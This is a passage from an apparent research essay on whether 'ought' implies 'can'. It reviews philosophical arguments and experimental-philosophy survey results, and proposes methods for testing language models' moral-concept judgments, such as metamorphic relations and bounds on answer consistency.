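If "bachelor" entails "male", competent speakers who know that Pat is not male should deny that Pat is a bachelor. If most of them accepted "Pat is not male, but she is a bachelor", that would be strong evidence against the entailment. *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* (Henne, Chituc and colleagues, 2016) applies the same test to OIC. If "ought" entails "can", competent speakers should deny that a person ought to do something whenever they understand that the person can't. Survey participants often did not, so Henne and colleagues conclude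 that OIC is not a conceptual truth.

But "implies" may mean something weaker than entailment. R. M. Hare thought that "ought" presupposes "can", just as "My cat is on the mat" presupposes that the speaker has a cat. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong proposed that "ought" conversationally implicates "can" when people use it to give advice. If a driver runs out of gas and a passer-by mentions a garage around the corner, the driver will assume that the garage is open, since the remark would not help otherwise. Likewise, advice does not help someone who cannot follow it. An implicature is not part of what the words mean, so a speaker can cancel it without contradiction, for example by adding that the garage is closed.

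| If "ought" and "can" are linked by | "He ought to, but he can't" is | Once we know he can't, "he ought to" is |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | a contradiction | false |
| Presupposition | defective, because it denies what it takes for granted | neither true nor false, on the usual account |
| Conversational implicature | consistent | possibly true, but useless as advice |

A model that accepts "he ought to, but he can't" breaks a conceptual constraint if "ought" entails "can", but makes no mistake if "ought" only implicates "can". Presupposition is harder to score because it survives negation, so "he isn't obligated to" would also presuppose that he can. The correct answer about an injured Walter would then be that the question of obligation doesn't arise, and a tester who wants to allow for presupposition has to include that answer as an option.

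King argues that neither weaker link between "ought" and "can" fits the way people talk. Suppose Avery says that Taylor should help his mother, and Zelda answers, "Well, no", because Taylor was in the accident too and can't get out of bed. Zelda is denying both that he should and that he can, which would be very strange if denying the "ought" took the "can" for granted. The implicature view does not easily explain the case of a drowning child fifty miles away, because the distance seems to make it false that you ought to save the child, not just unhelpful to say so. Sinnott-Armstrong answers that advisers in such cases withdraw their advice without denying it. King replies that advisers often don't mention that a claim has become false because it would be annoying to announce it.

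King's final argument is that people also rely on OIC in their own thinking, where there is no listener. In one example, a teacher thinks that a silent student ought to speak up in class, then finds out that the student is mute. She is mortified to have believed it, and doesn't merely decide that the thought was unhelpful. This seems right, and rules about being helpful to listeners can't easily explain it. But it doesn't establish entailment, and King rejects OIC elsewhere. The teacher has also learned that the student's silence is not his fault, and that alone might explain her change of mind.

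For "must", Kürthy and colleagues offer something close to a proof. They start from the linguist Angelika Kratzer's theory of words like "must" and "can", which is the standard theory in linguistics. On that theory:

1. "Elio can help his mother" is true if he helps her in at least one world compatible with his present circumstances.
2. "Elio must help his mother" is true if he helps her in all the morally best worlds compatible with those same circumstances.
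3. If "must" is true, there is at least one such world in which he helps her.
4. So if he must help her, he can.

The argument is valid, but it assumes that "must" and "can" range over the same set of worlds. Bradley denies this about the ideal "ought", which also covers worlds that the agent's circumstances rule out. The two positions are therefore compatible. If both are right, "Nixon must resign, but he cannot" is a contradiction, while "Nixon ought to resign, but he cannot" is true on one reading.

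### The case for the principle and the replies

Vranas argues for OIC in three steps, each of which is meant to be a conceptual truth:

1. If a person has an obligation to do something, the person has a reason to do it.
2. If a person has a reason to do something, doing it is one of the person's potential actions.
3. If doing something is one of a person's potential actions, the person can do it.

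Step 3 is true by definition, because Vranas defines potential actions by what the agent can do. Step 1 requires only a pro tanto reason. The argument therefore depends mainly on step 2, which Vranas admits may be more controversial than OIC itself.

We can draw on Streumer, who argues that a person has a reason to do something only if the person can do it. In one argument, Jane, an ordinary human being, seems to have no reason to travel back in time and prevent slavery, or to develop medicines against all known diseases by the end of the week. Streumer thinks the simplest explanation is that Jane can't do any of these things, rather than that each case has its own special rule.

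Another argument is that tables and chairs have no reasons to do anything, presumably because they can't do anything, and a person who can't perform an action is in the same position with regard to that action. Streumer also argues that if there were reasons to do the impossible, preventing slavery and the world wars would outweigh almost anything else we might do today. If we deliberated rationally, we would then keep concluding that we should attempt time travel.

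Henne, Semler and colleagues (2019), in *Against Some Recent Arguments for ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’*, argue that none of this supports OIC. Streumer's later reply quotes their main objections. They say that Jane has a reason to prevent slavery, because if she somehow became able to and did so, it would be wrong to claim that she acted without reason. Streumer answers that she would have a reason only once she was able to prevent it. They also say that tables lack reasons because they lack intentions and rationality. Streumer responds with the example of Kate, who is rational and has intentions but is irreversibly paralyzed. He says it would be odd if her rationality alone gave her reasons to do all the things she can't do. Finally, they object that we need not consider every reason when we deliberate. Streumer replies that we need to consider only the weighty ones, and that a reason to prevent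 slavery would be very weighty.

Streumer makes the stronger case in these exchanges, but by "reason" he means something a person should take into account in rational deliberation. His arguments therefore support OIC for the deliberative "ought", where Bradley already accepts it, and give little support to OIC for the ideal "ought". People say that teachers ought to explain things clearly, and they don't take it back when they meet a teacher who can't. They also say that kleptomaniacs ought not to steal and that ungrateful people ought to feel grateful. Vranas answers the gratitude example by noting that "ought" does not always ascribe an obligation to *do* something, as in "everyone ought to be happy". Bradley would call that the ideal "ought", so the two hardly disagree on this point.

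They do disagree about people who make themselves unable to do what they owe. The student at 8:57 is Vranas's example, and he thinks the obligation to hand in the paper has already expired. He compares the case to one where you promised to return a friend's book by 9 a.m. but left it in a distant country. At 8:30 you get the chance to buy the only other copy, which your friend would accept just as happily. You are clearly obligated to buy it and hand it over. If you still had the original obligation, you would owe your friend both copies by nine, and you don't. An opponent might answer that you owe the second copy only because you still owe the first.

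Vranas's other argument is harder to reject. Everyone agrees that by 9:01 the student has no obligation to hand in a paper by nine, so those who think the obligation lasted until nine have to explain what changed. The most they can point to is that at 8:59 the student could still, in principle, have typed a paper at superhuman speed, which hardly seems relevant to anyone's duties. Bradley can accept this argument about the "ought" used in deliberation and still hold that the student ought to hand in the paper in the sense tied to blame. Because philosophers disagree about such cases, a tester should score culpable inability like the student's separately from innocent inability like Walter's.

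Vranas also gives a reason to be cautious about the entailment test. A conceptual entailment need not be obvious, so "I ought, but I can't" could sound coherent and still be incoherent. This is fair, but it weakens the case for testing OIC at all, because the less obvious the entailment is, the less a violation reveals about whether a person or a model understands "ought".

### How to ask

A tester can ask a model to endorse the principle, to judge a case, or to judge an inference. Endorsement is easy to fake and hard to interpret, since a model that answers "it depends what you mean by 'ought'" gives much the same answer as Bradley.

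A question about an inference might read: "Walter cannot get to the airport. Does it follow that he is not obligated to pick Brown up?" This tests OIC in the direction that people normally use it. King observes that we usually argue from "he can't" to "so it isn't true that he ought to", and rarely from "he ought to" to "he can". The question also states the inability outright, so the model doesn't have to infer it from the story. But the word "follow" could lead a model to treat the question as an exercise in formal logic and answer no, because the premise contains nothing about obligation.

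A tester can ask how contradictory a sentence sounds and compare the rating with ratings of sentences whose status is clear. "Pat is not male, but she is a bachelor" is a contradiction, and "There's a garage around the corner, but it's closed" cancels an implicature. If a model rates "Walter ought to pick Brown up, but he can't" close to the sentence about Pat, it is treating the link between "ought" and "can" as an entailment, whereas a rating close to the garage sentence means it is treating the link as an implicature. Replacing "ought" with "must" would also test the prediction of Kürthy and colleagues.

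Judging cases is closest to what models do for their users, but cases bring in other facts besides inability. Defenders of OIC point out that we excuse people after a car accident. Henne and colleagues reply that the accident also removes the blame, so our change of mind may have nothing to do with ability. To separate ability from blame, a tester needs at least three versions of each story: Walter is able to go, Walter is unable through no fault of his own, and Walter is unable because he chose to be. If a model's verdicts depend on ability, "obligated" should become rare in both versions where he can't go. If it becomes rare only in the version where he is not at fault, the verdicts depend on blame.

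The tester also has to rule out performance errors, such as missing the fact that Walter can't go. In the experiments that Henne and colleagues describe, participants judged ability right before or after they judged obligation, and both judgments were about the same moment. The experimenters also reran an analysis without the participants who got the ability question wrong, and the results did not change. Both precautions work as well for models as for people.

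Some philosophers would say that the participants were using an everyday "ought", which differs from the refined one in philosophy. Henne and colleagues object that philosophers usually claim to be describing the ordinary concept. The worry may be more serious for a model, which was trained on both everyday and philosophical writing and might switch between the two senses depending on how a question is worded. Plainly worded questions that don't mention Kant or "ought implies can" should be more likely to test the ordinary concept.

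### Checking one answer against another

Testers can check whether two of the model's answers are consistent without knowing whether Walter really is obligated. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu introduced in 1998 for programs whose correct output is hard to establish. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) gives the example of a program that squares numbers. A tester who doesn't know the square of 7,316 can still enter 7,316 and −7,316 and conclude that the program has a fault if the results differ.

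Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as a conditional:

*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ))

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are inputs and *f* is the program, so *f*(*x*₁) is its output for *x*₁. Whenever the inputs stand in the relation *R*ᵢ, the outputs should stand in the relation *R*ₒ. For OIC, *x*₁ could be Walter's story followed by "Is Walter obligated, at this moment, to pick Brown up?", and *x*₂ the same story followed by "Is Walter able, at this moment, to pick Brown up?" The inputs share a story, act and time (*R*ᵢ), so if *f*(*x*₁) is "yes", *f*(*x*₂) should be "yes" too (*R*ₒ). A tester who has written this relation down can apply it to any number of stories.

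Cho and colleagues mostly worked with simpler relations, such as the rule that a paraphrase should get the same answer as the original. They found 191 relations in earlier research on language software, implemented 36 of them, and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, all of which are now old models. On average, 18% of the tests failed, but when the researchers checked 937 of these failures by hand, only about 60% were genuine. In many of the others, the paraphrase had changed the meaning, or the two answers differed but were both acceptable.

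OIC tests are likely to produce false alarms of this kind too. A model might apply "obligated" to the promise Walter made last week and "able" to his situation this morning. Or it might answer "able" because Walter could send his sister. The tester should read a sample of the apparent breaches before counting them all as real.

### Scoring the answers

Suppose that a tester asks the two questions about Walter in separate runs. The model answers that he ought to go in 60% of runs, and that he can go in 5%. No single run contains both answers, so the tester has to work out how often they would occur together. If the model answered both questions in one run at the same rates, the share of "ought but cannot" could not exceed 60%, because that is how often it answers "ought". It also could not fall below 55%, because the 5% of "can" answers could at most account for 5 of those 60 points. In general:

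- lowest possible share = P(ought) − P(can), or zero if that is negative
- highest possible share = P(ought) or 1 − P(can), whichever is smaller

The bounds in this example are tight enough to be useful. At least 55 of every 60 "ought" answers, or 92%, would come with "cannot". In replies that get Walter's ability right, the model calls him obligated 58% to 63% of the time. But with only 100 runs per question, chance could shift the 60% by about 10 points in either direction.

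The bounds can also be so wide that they are nearly useless. If the model answers "ought" half the time and "can" half the time, the share of breaches could be anywhere from zero to 50%. Pooling answers from different stories can widen the bounds unnecessarily. Suppose a model always answers "ought" and "can" about one story, and always answers "not obligated" and "cannot" about another. It never breaks OIC, but the pooled rates are 50% and 50%, which give the same wide bounds. A tester should work out the bounds for each story and then average them.

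Asking both questions in one run gives the share directly, but the answer to one question may affect the answer to the other. A model that has just said Walter can't go may answer "not obligated" to be consistent, or because the pairing reveals what is being tested. Using both methods would show how much this matters. If the combined question gives a figure outside the bounds by more than chance would explain, asking the questions together has changed the answers.

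Tests that look for changes in a verdict need a different correction. If a model answers "obligated" in 80% of runs on one fixed question, two independent runs will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. So if a tester changes Walter's name to Peter and finds that 33% of verdicts flip, the new name probably had no effect. The expected rate of disagreement between runs of the same question is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of one of the two verdicts. It is highest, at 50%, when the model is evenly split, and drops to 9.5% when the model gives one answer 95% of the time.

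A change in wording can affect the model's verdicts even when the flip rate is below the floor. Suppose the model answers "obligated" in 80% of runs under the original wording and in every run under the new one. Only 20% of pairs will then disagree, which is less than the original wording's floor of 32%. The fair comparison is with the average of the two wordings' floors, which is 16% here because the new wording's floor is zero. If *p* and *q* are the probabilities of "obligated" under the two wordings, the flip rate exceeds that average by exactly (*p* − *q*)². The 20-point shift in this example therefore adds only 4 percentage points to the flip rate, so it is usually better to report *p* and *q* themselves.

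## What people say about duties that cannot be met

To judge whether a model's answers about Walter are unusual, a tester has to know how people answer. Since 2015, philosophers and psychologists have run more than twenty small experiments on the question, mostly with paid online participants in the United States. In some, nearly everyone appears to reject OIC, and in others nearly everyone accepts it. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers worded their questions. The answers about people who make themselves unable to do what they owe are harder to explain.

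### Eight experiments against the principle

Buckwalter and Turri recruited online workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each participant read one short story, and about 40 people read each version. Participants chose among the four combinations of obligation and ability, then said whether the person in the story was "literally unable" to act and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the person deserved blame. In the first experiment, 80% of those who read about Walter's car accident chose "obligated" and "not able". All of them accepted that Walter was literally unable to go, and the average blame rating was only 1.95.

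In a second version of the story, Walter misses the airport run because of clinical depression. In this version, 88% of participants chose "obligated" and "not able", but only 32% accepted that he was literally unable to go, so most of those answers are weak evidence against "ought implies can". Of the 13 people who accepted that he was literally unable, 12 still called him obligated.

The next five experiments dealt with possible objections, such as that the result depended on one story or one word. These are the results for physical inability:

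| What changed | Story | Chose a duty together with an inability |
|---|---|---|
| The moral word | Michael, a playground safety worker, sees broken glass, but sudden paralysis in his legs stops him picking it up | 98% with "ought", 88% with "duty" |
| The point of view | The car accident happens to Walter, or to "you" | 78% for Walter, 91% for "you" |
| The stakes | Jessica, a lifeguard, cannot reach both of two drowning swimmers | 93% |
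| How long the inability has lasted | Michael is alone in a park when a girl starts to drown, but his legs are paralyzed | 88% if the paralysis is sudden, 95% if he has had it since birth |
| Who is unable | The girl is drowning, but Michael, or any human, would swim too slowly to save her | 90% for Michael, 95% for any human |

The result for lifelong paralysis is probably the most important. Michael has made no promise, has no special role, and has never been able to swim, so participants can't have been thinking of a duty he had before he lost the ability. One flaw in the experiment was that the alternative to "ought to save the girl" was "ought not save the girl", which nobody would want to choose. Buckwalter and Turri repeated it with 80 new people and the options "has a duty" and "does not have a duty", and 85% still said the lifelong-paralyzed Michael had a duty he could not perform.

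The seventh experiment tested whether participants were just ascribing obligations to everyone. Buckwalter and Turri varied whether Michael could save the girl and whether the question was about moral or legal obligation. When he was paralyzed, 78% said he was morally obligated but unable, while 74% said he was neither legally obligated nor able. Buckwalter and Turri take this to show that participants used the two concepts with care. But even when Michael could swim to the girl, only 39% said he was legally obligated to save her. That fell to at most 26% when he was paralyzed, and with groups of about 40, a drop of that size could be due to chance. Most participants apparently thought the law doesn't require bystanders to rescue anyone, so their answers about legal obligation are weak evidence about OIC.

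In the last experiment, Buckwalter and Turri returned to Walter's accident and asked one group about obligation and another about blame. In the first group, 85% said he was obligated but unable. In the second, 97% said he was unable and not blameworthy. Buckwalter and Turri tentatively suggest that ordinary morality rejects "ought implies can" and accepts "blame implies can". They also suggest that philosophers might have confused the two because people who want to excuse a blameless rule-breaker sometimes claim that no rule was broken, a habit Turri and a colleague had earlier named "excuse validation".

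Testing "blame implies can" also requires specifying when the person must be able to act. Cohen (2017), in *An Analysis of Recent Empirical Data on 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*, points out that a lifeguard can be blameworthy now for letting a child drown an hour ago, though the lifeguard cannot save the child now. The principle is plausible only if it concerns what the person could have done earlier. Walter's case does not properly test that version, because he was able to get to the airport until the crash and did nothing wrong before it.

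### Adams and the missed lunch

Chituc, Henne and colleagues thought that blame might directly affect judgments about "ought". In *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions* (2016), they compared the story in which Adams stays at home because he no longer wants lunch with one in which he sets out on time and his car breaks down. Participants read both stories and rated, from −50 to 50, whether it was still true at 11:45 that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon. When he had chosen to stay at home, 60% agreed that he ought to, and when his car had broken down, 68% disagreed. The Duke Chronicle's *Researchers question Kant’s ‘ought implies can’ principle* (2016) gave the number of participants as 79, which must refer to only one of the three experiments.

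In a second paper, Henne and the same three colleagues present these results as agreeing with Buckwalter and Turri's. The two sets of results agree about the Adams who stays at home, but hardly about the one whose car breaks down. Walter's crash and Adams's breakdown each prevent him from keeping a promise through no fault of his own. Yet about 80% of people said Walter was obligated, and only a minority said that Adams still ought to go. The question about Adams specified a time and contained the word "still", while the question about Walter did neither.

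In the second experiment, 195 people read about a businessman's adviser who has promised to meet his boss on the noon train. His car breaks down on the way to the station, and cell phones don't exist yet. Participants rated whether he ought to keep his promise, whether he could, and whether he was to blame for not keeping it. When the researchers repeated their analysis without the 29 people who said he could still keep it, "ought" ratings correlated weakly with "blame" ratings (*r* = 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match) and hardly at all with "can" ratings (*r* = 0.07). Chituc and colleagues conclude that blame, but not ability, affects "ought" judgments.

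This is a poor test of OIC, because everyone left in the analysis agreed that Adams could not keep his promise and differed only in how strongly they agreed. OIC predicts that all of them will deny that he ought to keep it, but not that a person who rated "can" at −50 will deny it more firmly than one who rated it at −30. Cohen adds that an unexpected breakdown is nobody's fault, so any participants who blamed Adams for it had probably misread the story.

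The third experiment varied whether the character was to blame for being unable to do something and whether he had promised to do it or merely wanted to. Participants tended to say that he ought to do it only if he had promised and was at fault. Henne and colleagues take this as a sign that people understood the words and used them carefully. But in one of the stories where the character was at fault, only 50% of answers conflicted with OIC.

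### How much the wording matters

In *Does ought imply can?* (2017), Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa argue that Buckwalter and Turri's participants were summarizing the story. Walter makes a promise, which obligates him, and then a crash leaves him unable to keep it. "Obligated, but not able" covers both events in order, and each of the other three options leaves one out. The instruction to choose the option that "best applies" also makes the question sound like a reading comprehension check.

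To test this, they gave 123 people the original Walter story with one of three sets of options. With the original wording, 88% chose "obligated, but not able". A second group saw the clauses reversed ("not physically able … but Walter is obligated"), and 47.5% chose that option. The last group's options used "even if" in place of "but" and "because" in place of "and". Only 5% of that group said Walter was obligated "even if" he was unable, while 88% said he was not obligated "because" he was unable.

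They then asked 43 people the original question and some follow-up questions. Of the 31 who had chosen "obligated, but not able" and accepted that Walter was literally unable to go, 23 said they had not meant that he was still obligated after the accident. One explained that Walter "WAS obligated". The other eight did mean it. They were a fifth of the 40 participants who accepted that he was unable, which is far below 80% but not negligible.

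Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa then redesigned the experiment. In the new version, Walter is in hospital. They first checked that participants understood he couldn't go, then asked for their personal opinion and told them there was no correct answer. Participants chose between "still obligated … even if he is unable" and "not obligated … because he is unable". Of 127 people, 126 chose the second option, and using "obligated", "duty" or "ought" in the question made no difference. Several gave reasons very close to OIC. One wrote that it "makes no sense to say he should do something he isn't able to."

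The same design gave less uniform results in the other stories. The share of participants who said the duty had lapsed was 86% for the safety worker, 79% for the lifeguard and 73% for the man who sees a girl drowning. Many of the remaining participants explained that the person should at least try, or should warn someone else, which is a different duty from the one in the question. In the drowning story, about half of the 11 who said "obligated" seem to have thought the man's sudden paralysis was fear that he could overcome. But a few participants wrote things like "That's his job", which look like real rejections of OIC. Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa suggest that some of them might have meant only that safety workers normally have such duties.

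The clause "because he is unable" could itself give people a reason to choose one of the answers. Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa tested this in the safety worker's story by removing both clauses, leaving only "still obligated" and "not obligated" under the circumstances. Without the clauses, 84% chose "not obligated", compared with 88% with them. The clauses therefore made little difference once the question was clearly about the present.

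Some of the difference might still come from a wish to excuse Walter. People who choose "Obligated, but not able" can excuse him while acknowledging his promise. "Still obligated, even if he is unable" sounds like a demand, and people who don't want to make that demand can only deny the obligation. Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa admit that excuse validation could have influenced their results. Adding the option "still obligated, but not to blame for failing" would help show how much.

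Turri, in *How “Ought” Exceeds but Implies “Can”*, replies that the time-based explanation is ad hoc and cannot cover the man whose legs have been paralyzed since birth. This is a good reply to that explanation. The redesigned drowning story used sudden paralysis of the whole body, so it did not retest the lifelong case. Participants may instead have meant that a drowning child calls for a rescue by whoever is there, which is close to what Bradley calls the ideal "ought". This is only a guess until someone tests the lifelong version using the clearer question.

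### When the inability is the person's own fault

Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa limit their conclusion to inability that is not self-imposed, since they did not test cases like the Adams who stays at home. They warn that participants may misread such stories because they are so strange, but they allow that the results might show that "ought" does not conceptually entail "can". Even then, they think the link between obligation and ability could be central to the ordinary concept even if it has exceptions, just as most people's concept of a bird includes flying but they still count penguins as birds.

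The question about Adams already specified 11:45 and contained the word "still", so it should have been harder to misread than the one about Walter. The philosopher Michael Hannon, whose study Cohen describes, repeated it and found that 70% agreed that Adams still ought to meet Brown. Hannon then asked participants which of three statements best described their view:

- Adams is obligated to do what is now impossible.
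- Adams ought to *have* met Brown, because he should have left earlier.
- Neither statement is right.

Of the 70% who had agreed, 58% chose the second statement. So at most the other 42%, or about 29% of all participants, can have meant that Adams had a present duty to do the impossible. But the first statement makes that view sound absurd, which probably discouraged some people from choosing it.

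Cohen suggests that blame explains why people misread even a question that specifies a time. People who want to blame someone tend to look for facts that justify it, a tendency psychologists call blame validation. Adams had a duty he could have fulfilled, and agreeing that he "ought" to meet Brown is a way of blaming him for not fulfilling it. Chituc and colleagues had rejected an explanation of this kind because "ought" and "can" ratings did not correlate in their second experiment. Cohen replies that Adams was blameless in that experiment, so its results can't show how people judge someone they do blame.

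Buckwalter and Turri think "ought implies can" seems true because people want to excuse others, while Cohen thinks the wish to blame others makes it seem false. Ratings alone are unlikely to settle which view is right, because both sides expect "ought" ratings to rise with blame.

### Asking people what they meant

Kyle Thompson (2019) instead had participants think aloud as they filled in questionnaires from Chituc and colleagues' experiments, then interviewed them. In the main story, Brown has agreed to meet Adams at a movie theater at 6:00. At 5:45 he decides he doesn't want to see the movie, and he waits five minutes so that he can't get there on time. Participants rated whether at 5:50 Brown could still make it on time, whether he was to blame for not making it, and whether he "ought to make it to the theater by 6".

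The ratings were similar to those in the original experiment. Most people agreed that Brown could not make it and was to blame, and they tended to agree, though less strongly, that he ought to make it. But *Qualitative Research Reveals a Potentially Huge Problem for Standard Methods* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) reports that almost 90% of participants kept to OIC in their spoken remarks, often by changing the question. Some said they meant that Brown ought to *try* to get there. Others meant that he should have left by 5:45, when he still could have made it. Schwitzgebel supervised Thompson's research and finds the interviews more convincing than the ratings.

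The statement about what Brown ought to do did not specify a time, but the one about his ability did. When the interviewer asked what Brown ought to do at a definite time, participants changed their answers. Thompson also noticed that they hesitated to say that Brown ought to do the impossible, which would be strange if they saw nothing wrong with it. The ratings of blame and ability seemed to match what participants thought, so the problem was mostly with the "ought" statement.

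In the comments on Schwitzgebel's article, Turri objected that Thompson had drawn conclusions about a whole literature after examining one earlier study with one new method. He said that literature had already used control conditions and other methods to rule out misreadings. He cited the contrast between moral and legal obligation as an example, although the figures for the version in which Michael can swim make that contrast less impressive. Turri also explained the interviews differently. People can use "ought" to describe an obligation, to encourage someone to fulfill it, or to blame someone for not fulfilling it. He thought participants first described Brown's obligation, then moved on in the interviews to the other uses, where ability matters more.

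Thompson answered that choosing a number on a scale is not the same as making a judgment, and that more questionnaires cannot show whether the first ones captured what people thought. This seems too sweeping, since Hannon's multiple-choice question uncovered much the same misreading as the interviews. But Turri's explanation has a problem too, because it works best for what people said in the interviews afterwards, and Thompson reports in *Intentional Inaction, Blame, and Obligation* that some remarks people made while still filling in the questionnaire contradicted their ratings.

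In the same discussion, the philosopher Joanna Demaree-Cotton argued that it is risky to infer from two ratings of one story that people reject a principle, because they may read the two questions differently. She considered it safer to compare stories that differ in a single respect. By that standard, the finding that people are more willing to say "ought" when Adams is at fault still stands, though it is less clear what it shows about OIC.

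### Describing a duty and encouraging someone to fulfill it

Turri's experiments support the view that "ought" has several uses. In the first experiment, 120 people read about Alex, who has promised to deliver a package by 4 p.m., and his sister Julia, who tells him that he ought to. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether Julia was describing a moral obligation that Alex had and whether she was encouraging him to go. When it was barely possible to arrive on time, the average ratings were 4.88 for describing and 5.83 for encouraging. When it was impossible, and Julia said so, the average for describing was about the same (5.08), but the average for encouraging fell to 4.33.

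Turri concludes that OIC is true when "ought" is used to encourage someone but false when it is used to describe an obligation. This would explain why philosophers disagree, because each side would have a different use in mind. But participants were judging what Julia was doing with her words. A person could answer that she was describing an obligation and still think she was wrong about it.

The second experiment avoids this problem. Turri gave 118 people a timeline from 1 p.m. to 5 p.m. and asked them to draw bars showing when various statements were true. In one version, Alex had to start driving by 3 p.m. to deliver a document by 4. On average, the bar for his ability ended at about 3:16 and the bar for the value of encouraging him at about 3:17, but the bar for his responsibility lasted until about 4:09. In another version, he could email the document right up to the deadline, and all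 three bars ended at about 4:00.

Turri calls this a conclusive answer to the claim that people were mixing up times. It is the best evidence on that side, because participants had to mark the times themselves. But the statement was about Alex's "responsibility", and Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa note that this word often refers to the duties that come with a role. Delivering the document can remain Alex's job until 4:00 even if nobody thinks he is still obligated to do it. Participants may also have assumed that he failed to leave in time, which would make him more like the Adams who stays at home than like Walter. Repeating the timeline task with the word "obligated" and a car crash would address both problems.

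In the third experiment, 202 people judged "ought" remarks that differed in tense and in whether Julia was speaking to Alex or about him. They took every remark to describe a responsibility. On average, they agreed that she was encouraging Alex only when she spoke to him in the present tense, and that she was blaming him only when she spoke to him in the past tense. These uses are close to the ones Bradley distinguishes, so a tester who uses "ought" alone can't be sure which use an answer reflects.

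### Point of view and language

People are also more willing to ascribe impossible duties to themselves than to others. Buckwalter and Turri found this when they replaced Walter with "you". *“Ought Implies Can,” Framing Effects, and “Empirical Refutations”*, by Kissinger-Knox, Aragon and Mizrahi, reports the same effect with 1,070 participants. In the story they read, someone with a broken leg boards a full train, and either "you" or a man called Alex stays seated. In half of the versions, the seated person is asleep and so, according to the researchers, unable to give up the seat. Participants agreed more strongly that the sleeper ought to give it up when the sleeper was "you". When the seated person was awake, the point of view made no detectable difference.

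Kissinger-Knox and colleagues argue that a point of view should not affect whether someone has a duty, so judgments that vary with it are biased and cannot refute OIC. They think the experiments show only that OIC is not intuitive, but their own data are weak evidence even for that. The median rating for whether the sleeper can give up the seat was 5 out of 7, so participants generally thought he could, perhaps because someone could wake him. Each participant also rated either "can" or "ought", not both, so nobody gave the pair of answers that would conflict with OIC.

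Mizrahi had used separate groups before. After an early experiment, reported in *Ought, Can, and Presupposition* (2015), he ran another about a professor who has promised to see a student and gets locked in a classroom. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave average ratings of 2.03 for whether the professor can keep the promise and 3.64 for whether he ought to. Mizrahi asked for ratings "taking into consideration all the facts", a phrase he added to exclude other senses of "ought". Cohen objects that the phrase leaves it unclear which moment the question is about, because all the facts include those from before the door locked.

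Ability judgments may need as much care as obligation judgments. *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility* describes an experiment in which people made ten kinds of moral judgment about 240 actions, either very fast or more slowly. It concludes that moral judgments depend on what people treat as possible by default. If so, someone who says on reflection that a sleeping man could wake up and stand may not have considered that possibility when judging what he ought to do.

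Nearly all of this evidence comes from English speakers. All participants in Buckwalter and Turri's experiments lived in the United States, and more than 90% in each experiment were native English speakers. Kissinger-Knox and colleagues suggest repeating the tests in other languages, whose words for obligation and ability may not match "ought", "must" and "can" in meaning. Until researchers have good data from other languages, a human baseline for OIC is a baseline for American English.

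### Choosing a human baseline

Both sides can accept that people seldom blame someone who is unable to meet a duty through no fault of their own, and that people say "ought" more readily when the person is at fault. The two sides still disagree about whether "ought" in those answers refers to a present duty or to an earlier failure. So no single percentage represents the human view of OIC, and a tester should compare a model with people who answered the same question about the same story.

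| Story | Question | People whose answer implied that the duty persists |
|---|---|---|
| Walter's car accident | Four options, "obligated, but not able" | 74% to 88% across five groups |
| Walter's car accident | The same options, inability first | 47.5% |
| Walter's car accident | "Even if" and "because" | 5% |
| Walter in hospital | "Still obligated" or "not obligated", as a personal opinion | 1 of 127 |
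| Safety worker, lifeguard, drowning girl | The same two options | 14%, 21% and 27% |
| Adams, whose car breaks down | Does he still ought to go at 11:45? | At most 32% |
| Adams, who chooses to stay at home | The same question | 60% and 70% in two studies |
| Adams, who chooses to stay at home | The same question, then Hannon's three statements | At most 29% |

The redesigned Walter study is the best baseline for innocent inability because it has the clearest question and a more precise result. Only one of its 127 participants thought the duty persisted, which would be very unlikely if more than about 5% of people held that view. Most of the other groups had about 40 members, so their percentages could easily be off by 12 points or more.

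The original wording is still worth using alongside the clearer one. A model that chooses "obligated, but not able" 80% of the time answers much as people do, and most people who give that answer accept OIC. If a model kept choosing "still obligated" under the clearer wording, it would disagree with almost everyone in the study.

Culpable inability needs its own baseline, and the 60% and 70% figures are suitable only for comparing ratings. Hannon's follow-up is better for finding out what an answer means, because a tester can easily repeat it word for word. Thompson's figure of almost 90% is harder to use this way because it depends on how a researcher interpreted each transcript.

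## Testing language models on ought implies can

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a language model on the stories about Walter or Adams. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) reran eight experiments on moral and legal judgment with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. The models matched people more closely in some experiments than in others, so a good match on other moral questions is a poor guide to how a model would answer about Walter. The nearest evidence comes from one set of questions about promises that are hard to keep, and from studies of how models handle words like "must" and "should". Most of this evidence concerns models from 2024, and newer ones may well behave differently.

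### Promises that are hard to keep

Park, Lee and Choi (2025) came closest to testing OIC, in *Deontological Keyword Bias*. They put together 110 short scenarios, each with a promise and an obstacle. In one, "you" have promised to clean the apartment you share, but you wake up on Saturday with a severe migraine and can barely move. Six models read a scenario and a decision ("You fulfill your promise"), then answered whether the decision "mandates compliance". Their aim was instead to find out whether adding words like "must" would produce more "yes" answers. Adding them made only a small difference, in no consistent direction.

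These scenarios are a weak test of OIC because the person may still be able to act despite the obstacle. In one, someone can barely move but may still be able to clean. In another, a food-bank volunteer is needed out of town for a family emergency. The volunteer could stay and work the shift, so a "no" might only mean that the family matters more. Every scenario also has an obstacle, so we can't tell whether the obstacle changed any verdicts. Even the result about "must" is hard to interpret, because the added word sometimes falls in an odd place. For example, a volunteer who "must promise to help" has to make the promise, which is different from having to help.

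### The effect of the word "must"

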